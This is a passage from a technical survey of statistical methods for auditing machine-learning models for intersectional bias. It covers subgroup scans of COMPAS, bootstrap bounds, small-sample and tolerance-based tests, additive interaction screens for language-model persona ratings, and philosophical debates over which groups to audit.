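Zhang and Neill use a parametric bootstrap to account for the size of the search. They repeatedly simulate new outcomes on the assumption that every predicted probability is correct, run the whole scan on each simulated dataset, and record the highest score. The p-value is the share of simulations whose highest score is at least as high as the real data's. This accounts for multiple comparisons because the scan has as many chances to find something by luck in each simulation as in the real data.

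Zhang and Neill applied the scan to COMPAS, using ProPublica's records of 6,172 defendants. COMPAS rates each defendant from 1 to 10, and they converted these ratings to probabilities of reoffending. They found that the probabilities were too low for people with more than five prior offences, of whom 72% reoffended compared with a predicted 60%, and too high for people with none. After adding prior offences to the model, they found two more subgroups with inaccurate predictions. Among men under 25, 60% reoffended, compared with a predicted 50%. Among women charged with misdemeanours who had a COMPAS rating of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10, 21% reoffended, compared with a predicted 38%. They found no significant bias by race.

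Kearns and colleagues objected that searching all possible subgroups creates a severe multiple-comparison problem and risks overfitting. They instead limit the VC dimension of the family of subgroups, which guarantees that the results carry over to new data.

The bootstrap addresses the part of the objection about false alarms, because it limits the chance of reporting any subgroup when all the predictions are right. It does not show that the reported subgroup has the right boundaries. There is no obvious reason why COMPAS should overestimate the risk of women rated 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 but not of those rated 4 or 7, so that list of ratings is probably partly due to chance. The scan also exaggerates the size of the bias, because it picks the subgroup in which real bias and chance add up to the highest score. When Zhang and Neill held out half of the records in several data sets, the significant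 subgroups showed bias in the same direction in the held-out half, but less of it.

The objection is weaker when applied to VC dimension. A family of 923,521 subgroups has a VC dimension of at most 19, because dividing 20 points in every possible way would take 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different subgroups. So Kearns and colleagues' sampling bound would apply to this family too.

The biases a scan finds can matter in practice. In a credit data set, Zhang and Neill found 825 borrowers with high credit use and several late payments. The model predicted a serious delinquency rate of 90% for them, but the actual rate was 79%. They made up 470 of the 496 people the model ranked as the riskiest 1%, and correcting their odds reduced their number in that group from 470 to 286. A later paper, *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023), uses fast subset scanning to look for intersectional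 bias.

### Bounding every subgroup at once

Zhang and Neill's p-value applies only to the subgroup with the highest score. Cherian and Candès instead calculate a bound on the disparity in every subgroup, so that all the bounds are correct at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The auditor needs only the model's decisions and the true outcomes for people who were not in its training data.

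The method draws a new sample of the same size from these records, with replacement, and records the largest increase in any subgroup's gap over its original value. After several hundred repetitions, the auditor takes the 95th percentile of these largest increases and subtracts it from every original gap to get the lower bounds. The gaps of overlapping subgroups change together in each new sample, so the method accounts for overlap and is less strict than the Bonferroni correction.

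This simple version fails when there are small subgroups. In a subgroup of five, replacing one person can change the acceptance rate by 20 percentage points, so the smallest subgroups determine the largest increase and every other subgroup gets the same huge margin. Cherian and Candès therefore multiply each change by the square of the subgroup's share of the records before looking for the largest. To get the margin for a particular subgroup, the auditor then has to divide by the same square:

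lower bound = measured gap − t / Pr(g)²

where t is the 95% value from the bootstrap. This goes too far the other way. A subgroup with 1% of the records gets a margin 10,000 times as wide as the margin for the whole population, while ordinary sampling theory suggests that ten times would be enough.

The solution is to include another factor in the bootstrap that grows as Pr(g)^1.5, which changes the margin to

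t / √Pr(g)

apart from differences in how much the measure varies within subgroups. This is the usual relation between sample size and uncertainty. Below a minimum share that the auditor chooses, such as 1%, the factor stops shrinking, because estimates for tiny subgroups are too unstable. A subgroup with half the minimum share gets a margin four times as wide as one at the minimum. The auditor can still check such a subgroup but will rarely learn much about it.

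Cherian and Candès tested the rescaling on simulated data, where they knew a model's true error in every range of an input variable. With 400 records, rescaled bounds designed to be simultaneously correct 90% of the time identified 43% of the ranges whose error was truly below a limit, compared with 15% without rescaling. But the 90% guarantee holds only in large samples. With 100 to 1,600 records, the rescaled bounds were all correct in 81% to 89% of trials.

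An auditor can use the bounds to certify a subgroup, which means showing that the model treats it acceptably, or to flag it, which means showing that the disparity exceeds a tolerance. Cherian and Candès consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, because it declares a harmful model safe. They therefore limit the family-wise error rate for certificates but only the false discovery rate for flags. A subgroup with little data will often get neither a certificate nor a flag, so the lack of a flag is not evidence of fairness.

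Cherian and Candès audited COMPAS. Its developer, Northpointe, had defended it by comparing positive predictive values, the share of people rated high-risk who go on to reoffend. Cherian and Candès certified, with 90% confidence, that this share is at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, so a high rating does not overstate the risk more often for Black defendants as a whole. Using simultaneous intervals for combinations of race, sex and age, they could confirm the company's claim for several subgroups of Black defendants but not all.

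They then searched records on 6,781 defendants for subgroups with a false positive rate more than 5 points above average, limiting the false discovery rate to 10%. Among Black defendants, the disparity was concentrated in the young. The method also flagged nearly every other subgroup under 25. It flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25 for positive predictive values at least 5 points below average. These subgroups are nested, so the three flags may reflect one disparity. The flags are consistent with Zhang and Neill's finding that COMPAS overestimates the risk of some women, although both analyses use records that ProPublica collected.

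If the collection of subgroups is infinite, Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the records, searching one half for a short list of describable subgroups, and testing that list on the other half. This would also avoid the exaggeration in a subset scan, but the search and the test would each have less power because they use only half the records.

### Small subgroups need different intervals

Resampling and standard formulas can both be badly wrong for a subgroup of a few people. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* deals with this by changing the method according to the number of records. It measures the gap between a subgroup's acceptance rate and everyone else's. If there are at least 30 accepted and 30 rejected people both inside and outside the subgroup, it uses the standard large-sample (Wald) interval:

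gap ± 1.96 × √( r(1 − r)/n + r′(1 − r′)/n′ )

where r and n are the subgroup's acceptance rate and size, and r′ and n′ are those of everyone else. If any of the four counts is below 30, the method uses a Bayesian interval. It starts by treating all possible combinations of the four proportions as equally likely, updates this with the observed counts, draws many plausible values of the gap, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of them. In either case, the auditor reports a violation if the interval excludes zero.

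The Adult census data show why the change of method matters. These are the 95% intervals for the gap in four subgroups, in percentage points:

| Subgroup | People | Large-sample interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
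| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The large-sample interval for the two girls, −20.4 to −19.2, is far too narrow. The model gave neither of them a positive prediction, so r is zero and the formula treats their rate as known exactly. The bootstrap gives the same interval, because every resample of these two girls also has a rate of zero. With 1,522 people, all the methods nearly agree.

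Some subgroups are too small for any disparity to be statistically significant. If a model rejects 90% of the population, a subgroup needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before an auditor can conclude that the model disadvantages it. Even then, a fair model would have a 2.5% chance (0.9³⁵) of rejecting all 35. If the model rejects half the population, nine rejections in a subgroup of ten are enough.

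The test also picks out different subgroups than Kearns and colleagues' product of group size and gap. On both the Adult and COMPAS data, no single cutoff on the product separated the subgroups with significant gaps from the rest. This is because the statistical error in a rate shrinks with the square root of a subgroup's size, while the product weights the gap by the size itself.

However, the size-adaptive test does not correct for multiple comparisons. It tests every subgroup at the 5% level, so an auditor who applied it to 1,000 fair subgroups could expect about 50 false alarms. The auditor would have to correct the resulting p-values, for example with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

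### Allowing for a tolerable gap

A gap can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. If a model accepts 50% of the population and 49% of a subgroup of 100,000 people, the difference is more than six standard errors, and the size-adaptive test would report it. Cherian and Candès avoid this by flagging only gaps above a tolerance. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) also uses a tolerance, but provides separate tests for formally declaring a violation and for giving early warning.

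The formal test uses empirical likelihood, which does not require resampling or a formula for the variance. It gives every record a weight and changes the weights as little as possible until the weighted data have a particular gap. The more the weights must change, the worse that gap fits the data. The test compares the best fit among tolerable gaps with the best fit among all gaps in the harmful direction. It also gives a lower bound on the true gap. If the tolerance is 5 points, a lower bound of 7 points is enough to declare a violation, while a lower bound of 3 points shows that there is a gap but not that it exceeds the tolerance. In large samples, the chance of a false declaration is 5% if the true gap is exactly at the tolerance, and it approaches zero if the gap is smaller.

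For early warning, Tang and colleagues accept more false alarms to miss fewer violations. Under their simulation settings, the more sensitive of their two screening tests has a 12.6% chance of raising an alert when the gap is exactly at the tolerance. When the gap is 1.5 standard errors above the tolerance, the chance is about 56%, compared with 44% for the formal test.

Screening probably does not need a special test. Part of the screening statistic compares two random halves of the same subgroup, which have the same expected rate whether or not the model is fair. This comparison provides no information about the disparity, and in large samples it gives even a perfectly fair subgroup a 5% chance of an alert. An ordinary one-sided test with a 12.6% chance of a false alarm when the disparity equals the tolerance would detect the same 1.5-standard-error excess about 64% of the time, and would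 almost never raise an alert for a perfectly fair subgroup with plenty of data.

Tang and colleagues combine the formal test with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to audit many subgroups. They prove that this limits the false discovery rate when the subgroups are disjoint, so the proof covers a set of intersectional cells but not a collection that also includes broader groups such as women or Black people.

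### Penalising well-evidenced gaps in training

A model trained to remove every measured gap can overfit, because some gaps exist only in the training data. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes SAFER, a training method that puts most of its penalty on gaps backed by good evidence. It uses a measure called significant excess, the distance between zero and the nearer end of a gap's confidence interval. If a gap of 15 points has an interval from 5 to 25, the significant excess is 5 points. If the interval runs from −3 to 33, the excess is zero because the interval includes zero.

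Training needs a measure that changes smoothly as the model changes, so SAFER replaces each yes-or-no decision with a steep curve around the cut-off score. It then compares each subgroup with everyone else using a likelihood-ratio test, and penalises the part of the gap that exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. It treats this threshold as fixed within each training step, because otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by making the estimate less certain instead of shrinking the gap. A second, very small penalty applies to all gaps, since the main penalty becomes too weak as a gap approaches the threshold.

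The main experiments compared true positive rates across subgroups on five data sets. For each method, the table gives the lowest log loss among the settings that at least halved the average significant excess:

| Data set | SAFER | Penalty on every gap | Better of two other penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.383 | 0.411 | 0.427 |
| COMPAS | 0.625 | 0.634 | 0.637 |
| German Credit | 0.535 | 0.536 | 0.541 |
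| Taiwan Credit | 0.448 | 0.453 | 0.462 |
| Public health coverage | 0.520 | 0.522 | 0.524 |

SAFER had the lowest loss on all five datasets, but the difference was large only on Adult and negligible on German Credit. The comparison also favours SAFER, because SAFER was designed to reduce this loss.

The significance threshold explains only part of the advantage. Removing it did not change the results on COMPAS, where most subgroups had significant gaps anyway, and worsened them on Adult only under strong penalties. The threshold mattered most on German Credit, where a standard model had almost no significant gaps. Without the threshold, a strong penalty raised the log loss there from about 0.53 to about 0.69, which is no better than giving everyone a score of 0.5.

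Simulated data provide more direct evidence of overfitting. The researchers set the true positive rate to 0.85 in the main population and 0.70 in the harmed subgroups, a gap of 0.15. In the smallest harmed subgroups, penalizing every gap reduced the average gap by 0.090 in the training data but by 0.037 in new data. At a similar log loss, SAFER reduced it by 0.098 in the training data and 0.071 in new data. In the larger harmed subgroups, SAFER's advantage at equal log loss was not statistically significant.

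In the same simulations, the test detected the planted gap in about 9% of runs when a subgroup had 5 people with a positive true label, 52% when it had 30, and 95% when it had 120. The whole subgroups were larger, but only people with a positive true label affect the true positive rate.

SAFER's threshold does not correct for multiple comparisons. In the simulations, at least one of the ten fair subgroups exceeded it in six runs out of ten. A Bonferroni correction for 1,000 subgroups would prevent most of these false positives, but it would also reduce the detection rate at 120 people from 95% to less than half.

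SAFER will therefore usually withhold most of the penalty that would reduce a real gap of 0.15 in a subgroup with five such people. This raises the question of who should bear the burden of proof when the test has low power. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating such subgroups as unresolved and reporting their sizes, their measured gaps and the smallest gap the test could have detected.

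## Counting only effects beyond the sum of separate attributes

A statistical test can show that a model treats Black women worse than other people, but the cause may be a bias against women plus a bias against Black people, with nothing specific to the combination. Some researchers therefore want auditors to report a subgroup as intersectional only if its treatment differs from what its separate attributes predict. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, base this standard on Crenshaw's statement that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism".

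### Sums and interactions

Two attributes have additive effects when the effect of one is the same whatever the value of the other. Any departure from this is an interaction. For acceptance rates, its size is

rate for Black women − rate for Black men − rate for white women + rate for white men

Suppose two lenders accept these percentages of applicants from four equally large groups:

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Interaction |
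|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 50 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Lender B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 | −20 |

Lender A penalises an applicant 10 points for being a woman and 10 points for being Black. These two penalties account for the whole 20-point gap between Black women and white men. Lender B penalises only Black women.

The two cases need different remedies. If lender A raises its acceptance rate by 10 points for all women and by another 10 for all Black applicants, every group reaches 50%. At lender B, women are also 10 points behind men on average, and Black applicants 10 points behind white applicants. But the same correction at lender B would result in rates of 50% for white men and Black women and 60% for white women and Black men. Holman and Walker (2020), in *Understanding unequal ageing*, similarly argue that if attributes interact, public policies that address one type of discrimination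 at a time may not fully help people who face several.

Ignoring an interaction can also lead researchers to misidentify which group is harmed. Holman and Walker describe a study of referrals for cardiac catheterisation, a heart procedure, that estimated only the separate effects of race and sex. It concluded that men and white people were more likely to be referred. When the analysis included an interaction between race and sex, only Black women had lower odds of referral.

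*Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) gives an earlier formal version of this view. It splits the variance of a model's output into shares due to each attribute alone and a share due to their interaction. In the earlier example of 400 applicants, where the model accepts only Black men and white women, the interaction between race and sex explains all of the variance.

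### Why the usual rule flags a plain sum

Audits of language models often compare several ratings at once. Suppose a model rates a woman 3 points higher on anxiety than a Hindu man, and rates a Muslim 4 points higher on depression. If the effects simply add, it rates a Muslim woman 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression. Her distance from the Hindu man is then

√(3² + 4²) = 5

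According to Rahul and colleagues, audits of hiring, medical question answering and education have called a combination of attributes intersectional if it fares worse than each attribute alone. The Muslim woman meets this condition, since 5 is more than both 3 and 4, although the combination itself has no effect on her ratings.

This happens whenever the two effects do not strongly oppose each other. Let u and v be the shifts that the two attributes cause. Without an interaction, the combination is farther from the reference than either attribute alone exactly when

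u · v > −½ × the smaller of |u|² and |v|²

The dot product u · v is positive if the shifts point in similar directions and zero if they are at right angles. If the shifts have equal length, the rule flags a plain sum when the angle between them is less than 120°.

The rule can also miss real interactions. If being Muslim instead lowered the anxiety rating by 4 points, the separate effects would put a Muslim woman 1 point below the reference. An interaction of 1.5 points in either direction would still leave her less than 4 points from the reference, so the rule would not flag her. In the original example, an interaction of 1.5 points raises her distance from 5 to 6.5 if it is in the same direction as the sum of the separate effects, but only to about 5.2 if it is at a right angle to that sum.

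Another way to audit combinations is to add a second attribute to a test case and record how the score changes. In one comparison in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026), adding "White" lowered Claude 3.5's score by 0.118 and adding "Black" raised it by 0.170. Rahul and colleagues object that this benchmark also lacks an additive baseline across all attributes.

### The Additive Intersectional Screen

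The method that Rahul and colleagues propose, the Additive Intersectional Screen, measures each subgroup's distance from an additive prediction. It fits one linear regression to all the data:

predicted rating = constant + gender effect + age effect + orientation effect + class effect + religion effect + caste effect

Each attribute value has its own coefficient, and there are no terms for combinations. A person's residual is the difference between their actual and predicted ratings. The screen averages the residuals across a subgroup and takes the length of that average, which Rahul and colleagues call the additive residual distance. In the example of the Muslim woman, the distance is 0 if there is no interaction and 1.5 if there is an interaction of 1.5 points in any direction.

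The regression includes all six attributes because a subgroup defined by two of them may differ from others in the remaining four. If the subgroup contained unusually many poor people, the effect of poverty would appear as an interaction in a regression on only the two attributes.

Even without interactions, chance gives every subgroup some residual distance, so the screen has to estimate how large these distances would be. A standard way to do this is to shuffle identities among people, but that removes the effects of single attributes as well as the interactions, so almost any subgroup looks unusual if identity matters at all. The screen instead keeps each person's predicted ratings and randomly flips the sign of the residuals. An interaction pushes the residuals of a subgroup's members in the same direction, so the flips cancel it out, but the single-attribute effects remain in the predictions.

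The screen does this 2,000 times and refits the regression each time. It flags a subgroup if its distance, adjusted for the subgroup's size, is greater than the largest adjusted distance in 95% of the repetitions. The aim is to limit the family-wise error rate to 5%.

### Tests with known interactions

Rahul and colleagues tested the screen on 150 synthetic datasets, each with 738 subgroups. They built the datasets from three language models' real answers, keeping the effects of single attributes and removing the interactions, so every flag was a false alarm. They then planted interactions of known size to see how many each method could find:

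| Measure | Comparison data | Datasets with a false flag | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farther than each attribute alone | Identities shuffled | 100% | 66.1 | 47.9% |
| Farther than each attribute alone | Single-attribute effects kept | 2.7% | 0.03 | 32.4% |
| Additive residual distance | Single-attribute effects kept | 8.7% | 0.09 | 84.4% |

Correcting the usual rule with better comparison data removed nearly all its false alarms, but the corrected rule still missed two-thirds of the interactions. The direction of the interaction explains much of this failure. When a moderate interaction (0.4 standard deviations) pointed the same way as the sum, the corrected rule detected 43% of cases and the screen detected 38%. When the interaction was at a right angle to the sum, the corrected rule detected none and the screen detected 53%.

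The gap between 84% and 32% overstates the screen's general advantage, because the planted interactions copied a pattern that the screen had found in real answers. In another test, with five randomly chosen subgroups and answers rounded to whole numbers, the screen found 29.5% of interactions of one standard deviation and the corrected rule found 5.2%. For interactions twice as large, the screen found 78.1% and the corrected rule found 69.2%.

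The screen is also weak when an interaction affects only one question, because it averages over all the questions. It found 53% of such cases. A separate regression for each question found 97%, but about half of its flags were false.

A more serious problem is that rounding can create an interaction in a model's answers when the underlying effects are additive. Suppose the model's underlying rating of a person is 2.2, and each of two attributes adds 0.2. The rating is 2.4 with one attribute, which rounds to 2, and 2.6 with both, which rounds to 3. In the rounded answers, neither attribute has an effect alone, but together they add 1.

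On rounded answers with no planted interaction, the screen raised a false alarm in 20% of datasets, four times the intended rate. This figure leaves out flags on subgroups where rounding alone creates a detectable interaction. Including them, as the study's preregistration implies, raises the rate to 40%. The published alternatives raised false alarms in 73% to 100% of datasets. When Rahul and colleagues kept the rounded noise but made the expected answers exactly additive, the screen's rate fell to 4.7%. The test therefore works on whole-number answers, but it cannot distinguish an interaction in a model's judgement from one that the answer format creates.

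### Ten thousand Indian personas

To audit real models, Rahul and colleagues wrote descriptions of 10,000 imaginary Indians. They assigned gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class and caste independently, then chose a religion in which the person's caste occurs. In a real population these attributes are correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate. Each description places the person in an everyday scene, such as a queue at a public office. Language models rated the person on 82 questionnaire items, which give scores for nine traits, including extraversion, anxiety and depression.

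In 13 open models, the screen flagged an average of 22 of the 738 subgroups, or 3.0%. The usual rule, with shuffled identities, flagged 52, or 7.1%, and only about nine subgroups were on both lists. The usual rule had flagged more subgroups, 66 on average, in the synthetic data without interactions, so its 52 flags are little evidence that any attributes interact.

Combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation make up less than 2% of the subgroups but a third of the screen's flags. All 13 models rated both queer and heterosexual transgender people differently than the separate effects of the two labels would predict. Assigning attributes independently also produced contradictory descriptions, such as a lesbian man, and some other flags may reflect a model's reaction to the contradiction.

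The interactions were small on any one trait. In a typical model, a queer transgender person's anxiety score was 0.28 points lower than expected from the separate labels, on a scale from 0 to 21. When Rahul and colleagues reworded the prompts, the main combinations still interacted in most models, but this reduction weakened or disappeared. Only about half of all flagged subgroups were significant again in a new sample. That sample was half the size, so lower statistical power may explain some of the failures to replicate.

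The screen could not test many of the combinations of caste and class, because each had fewer than 50 people. Rahul and colleagues therefore also wrote four versions of the same description, changing the caste label, the class label, both or neither. Changing "Brahmin" to "Dalit" and "rich" to "poor working class" produced a clear interaction in 12 of the 13 models. Differences in people's other attributes cannot explain this interaction, because only the two labels changed.

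### What existing fairness measures detect

Differential fairness and the other measures in earlier sections compare outcomes between subgroups, regardless of the cause of any difference. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested how such measures respond to additive bias and to interactions between attributes. They consider the distinction legally important because courts may not recognise harm that comes only from the combination of attributes.

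Kanubala and Valera simulated loan decisions in five datasets of 10,000 people each. The first had no bias, the second an effect of a single attribute, the third separate effects of gender and race, the fourth an effect of their combination only, and the fifth both separate and combined effects. The measures included Kearns and colleagues' weighted gap and several ratios between acceptance rates. They were higher for the separate effects than for the combination alone, and highest for the data with both. Kanubala and Valera conclude that existing measures respond more strongly to additive bias than to interactions.

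That ranking can change with the amount of each bias in the simulation, and the amounts were not matched. The strength parameters were 0.85 and 0.90 for the separate effects and 2.00 for the combination. At both lenders in the earlier table, the lowest acceptance rate is 0.6 times the highest, so they score the same on a ratio measure. But the largest weighted gap is 0.025 at lender A and 0.0375 at lender B, where the bias is an interaction.

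The combination-only dataset also does not meet Kanubala and Valera's own definition of intersectional discrimination, which requires that neither gender nor race has an average effect on its own. It does not meet this requirement because an effect on Black women alone changes the averages for women and for Black people, as it does at lender B.

They also found, more reliably, that all the measures rose steadily as either kind of bias grew stronger. A high value therefore does not show which kind is present, and finding out requires estimating the interaction separately.

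### Harm without an interaction

An auditor who reported only interactions would report lender B and leave out lender A, although both refuse 70% of Black women. Additive harms can also become very large as attributes accumulate. Six attributes that each lowered an applicant's chance of a loan by 8 percentage points would together lower it by 48 points without any interaction.

Intersectionality theory does not clearly support leaving out cases where the effects of separate attributes simply add up. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between interlocking systems of oppression, which the theory describes, and interactions in a regression. Black women may have experiences that nobody else has, yet the effect on a particular outcome may equal the sum of the separate effects of race and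 gender. Failing to find a significant interaction therefore "says nothing about the validity of intersectionality". Interactions are also harder to detect. With four equally large groups, detecting one takes about four times as many people as detecting a difference of the same size between men and women.

In health research, most inequality between subgroups appears to be additive. In *Socioeconomic differences in body mass index in Spain*, the separate effects of attributes explained 86% of the variation between subgroups and interactions explained 14%. Holman and Walker report a similar pattern for large health gaps and reject the assumption that intersectionality refers only to multiplicative effects.

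An interaction need not be harmful either. Under the main wording of the persona audit, queer transgender people got lower anxiety ratings than their separate labels predict. Rahul and colleagues acknowledge that their screen does not measure harm and that auditors must judge it separately. Bénesse and colleagues note that the goal is usually fairness on single attributes as well as on their interactions.

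The objection therefore rules out using the screen to decide whose treatment to report, but not using it to explain a gap. An auditor can report that Black women are 20 points behind white men at both lenders, and that separate effects of race and sex account for the whole gap only at lender A.

### How the scale changes the answer

Whether two attributes interact also depends on how the auditor measures their effects. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, give these risks of lung cancer:

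| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.11% | 0.67% |
| Smokers | 0.95% | 4.50% |

If the effects added, smokers exposed to asbestos would have a risk of 1.51%. Their actual risk is about three times as high, so the interaction is positive on an additive scale. If the effects multiplied, the risk would be about 5.8%, which is more than their actual risk, so the interaction is negative on a ratio scale.

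The same reversal occurs in IBM's results in *Gender Shades*. Adding the separate effects of sex and skin type predicts an error rate of 18.8% for darker-skinned women, far below the actual 34.7%, while multiplying them predicts an impossible 284%.

Changing the scale cannot make every interaction disappear. If two effects multiply exactly, the interaction on the additive scale is

(rate with the first attribute − rate with neither) × (rate with the second − rate with neither) / rate with neither

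This is zero only if one of the attributes has no effect. Two attributes that both affect an outcome must therefore interact on at least one of the two scales. In the earlier example, where being a woman and being older each multiply the acceptance rate by 0.8, older women's rate of 32% is 2 percentage points higher than the additive scale predicts. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that finding an interaction on some scale is uninteresting in itself, and that researchers should choose the scale that suits their purpose.

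For public health, they recommend always checking for interactions on the additive scale, because it relates directly to numbers of people. If the effects in the table are causal, protecting 1,000 smokers from asbestos would prevent about 36 cancers, compared with about six for 1,000 non-smokers. Measured as a ratio, the effect is larger for non-smokers, since asbestos multiplies their risk by 6.1 and smokers' risk by 4.7. The same reasoning supports the additive scale for loans, where each percentage point corresponds to a number of refused applicants. The four-fifths rule, however, uses a ratio of selection rates, so an auditor who follows it has a reason to look for interactions on the multiplicative scale.

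The persona audit has no such natural unit, because a point of agreement on a questionnaire does not correspond to a number of people. The share of flagged subgroups rose from 3.0% to 7.5% when Rahul and colleagues analysed individual questions instead of trait scores. The main combinations of gender identity and orientation appeared in both analyses. For queer transgender people, the anxiety effect under the main wording also had the same direction in models that treat the answers as ordered categories, so rounding is unlikely to explain that result.

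Some interactions exist on every scale that keeps outcomes in the same order. Among the 400 applicants, being a woman lowers the acceptance rate for Black people and raises it for white people. These two effects can't be equal on any of these scales, because they have opposite signs. An auditor can report such a reversal without defending a choice of scale. For any other interaction, the auditor should choose the scale before looking at the results.

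## Limiting audits to groups with social or legal meaning

Zhang and Neill's scan found that COMPAS overestimated the risk of women with misdemeanour charges and certain ratings. But no law or custom recognises these women as a group, and no court or employer has singled them out as one. On one view of fairness, the scan therefore found an inaccuracy rather than discrimination. People who hold this view want auditors to take the subgroup collection G from an account of who suffers discrimination and why. Auditors could then use data to measure how a model treats those groups, but not to decide which groups matter.

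### Why irrelevance to merit is not enough

One principle of fairness is that people who deserve the same treatment should have the same chance of getting it, whatever else is true of them. An innocent defendant's chance of acquittal, for example, should not depend on sex, race, height or date of birth. An auditor who applied this principle would not have to choose which groups matter, because G would contain every group defined by something other than what its members deserve. However, *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (Cangiotti and Loi, 2022) proves that hardly any real procedure could meet this requirement.

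Their main example is a criminal trial. The procedure is fair to two groups, A and B, if

Pr(convicted | innocent, A) = Pr(convicted | innocent, B)

Pr(convicted | guilty, A) = Pr(convicted | guilty, B)

Any feature other than guilt or innocence is "morally arbitrary", so it can define groups that deserve equal chances.

The next step in the proof is to consider everything that determines a verdict, including the evidence, the defendant's tone of voice, the temperature of the courtroom and whether the judge is hungry. In a deterministic procedure, the same facts always produce the same verdict, so they divide defendants into a group that will be acquitted and a group that will be convicted. Suppose a court tries 100 innocent people and convicts ten of them. Those ten were certain to be convicted, and the other 90 had no chance of conviction. Because the court made mistakes, the two groups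 don't match the division between innocent and guilty. Both groups are therefore morally arbitrary, and the procedure is unfair to one of them. The same argument applies to a court whose only mistakes are acquitting guilty people.

The only exceptions to the proof are a perfect procedure, a court that convicts everyone or acquits everyone, and a lottery that ignores the evidence. Adding some chance to an ordinary trial does not make it an exception. If a court convicted 90% of defendants who faced strong evidence and 10% of the rest, innocent people who faced strong evidence would still be nine times as likely to be convicted as other innocent people.

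Kearns and colleagues had already reached a similar result for classifiers, but Cangiotti and Loi draw the ethical conclusion that a theory of what people deserve cannot also determine which groups should have equal chances. They consider the objection that the evidence is not morally arbitrary, because it tracks innocence to some extent. They reply that sex might also correlate with guilt in some population, and most people would still think it unfair to convict by sex. Anyone who wants to protect groups defined by sex, but not groups defined by the evidence, needs some other way to tell them apart.

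One response is to give up group fairness and only minimise undeserved outcomes. Cangiotti and Loi prefer to keep group fairness for a restricted set of groups and look for a separate theory that justifies the restriction. In their example, 2,000 of 6,000 male defendants and 500 of 4,000 female defendants are guilty. A court can meet the restricted requirement for both sexes by convicting 75% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent in each group. But 400 of the 1,900 convicted men are then innocent (21%), compared with 350 of the 725 convicted women (48%). This is the same conflict between equal error rates and calibration as in the rain forecasts.

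The proof shows that G needs a limit, but the limit doesn't have to depend on social meaning. Limiting G to groups defined by simple rules about protected attributes, as Kearns and colleagues do, also avoids the impossibility, because such rules usually can't describe everything that leads to a decision. Preferring socially meaningful groups therefore requires a further reason.

### Where a group's meaning can come from

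Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, limit group fairness to socially salient groups, such as those defined by gender or race, because theories of discrimination are about these groups. They also require that membership could plausibly cause inequality, directly or indirectly. People born on odd-numbered dates would fail both conditions, even if a model made more mistakes about them.

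Salience changes from place to place. *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness* (Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues, 2025) cites a scholar whose gender was most salient in religious settings in Egypt, while in the United Kingdom her race and precarious position mattered more. An auditor who used one country's list of salient groups in another could miss the groups that are important there. A model may also harm a group that nobody has yet noticed, which is why Kearns and colleagues did not rely on a list.

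Auditors who use the attributes protected by law don't have to justify the list themselves, and people who are harmed sometimes have a legal remedy. The law can also recognise harms that fall on a combination of attributes. Roy and colleagues give the example of headscarf bans for teachers in some German kindergartens, which specifically affect religious Muslim women. But European Union law on private discrimination applies only to the grounds it lists, and these don't include poverty, although poverty is socially salient and a common cause of unequal treatment.

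A third source is the judgement of the people a model affects. *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame* (Vethman, Smit and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers work with these people to define possible harms before choosing a measure of fairness. It also recommends offering them shared control of the process, paying them, and giving them a safe way to raise concerns, collectively and anonymously if necessary. They may know about combinations of characteristics that are missing from both the law and official statistics. In a 2015 European survey that Roy and colleagues cite, about a quarter of reported discrimination involved more than one ground.

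Personal experience has limits too. A rejected applicant rarely knows how a model treated everyone else, and so may miss a disparity that an audit would find. The people a developer consults may also be the most privileged members of a disadvantaged group, a risk Vethman and colleagues ask teams to consider.

### Kong's dilemma

All three sources still require someone to decide which attributes to combine. The philosopher Youjin Kong argues in *(Un)Fairness in AI*, on the Blog of the APA, that the usual approach has no good way to make this decision. She considers a company that combines race, gender and disability, each with two values, and gives all eight groups a 30% chance of being hired. If fairness requires parity for every combination of attributes, the company must further divide Black women by class, sexuality and so on until each group contains one person, leaving no groups to compare.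 If fairness requires parity only for some combinations, someone has to choose them, and an arbitrary choice allows fairness gerrymandering.

Kong argues that choosing subgroups by statistical significance hides a political choice about what counts as relevant. Under this criterion, if race and gender make a significant difference to hiring and disability does not, the company could compare the four combinations of race and gender and ignore disability. Kong's example of the problem is Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary person whom airport scanners wrongly flag as a security risk. If a system can only label people as male or female, nobody can use its data to test whether being nonbinary makes a difference.

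The computational methods do resolve the part of the dilemma about endlessly dividing groups. Kearns and colleagues limit the division with a fixed family of rules, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues with a minimum group size. The amount of data available gives a principled reason for where to stop.

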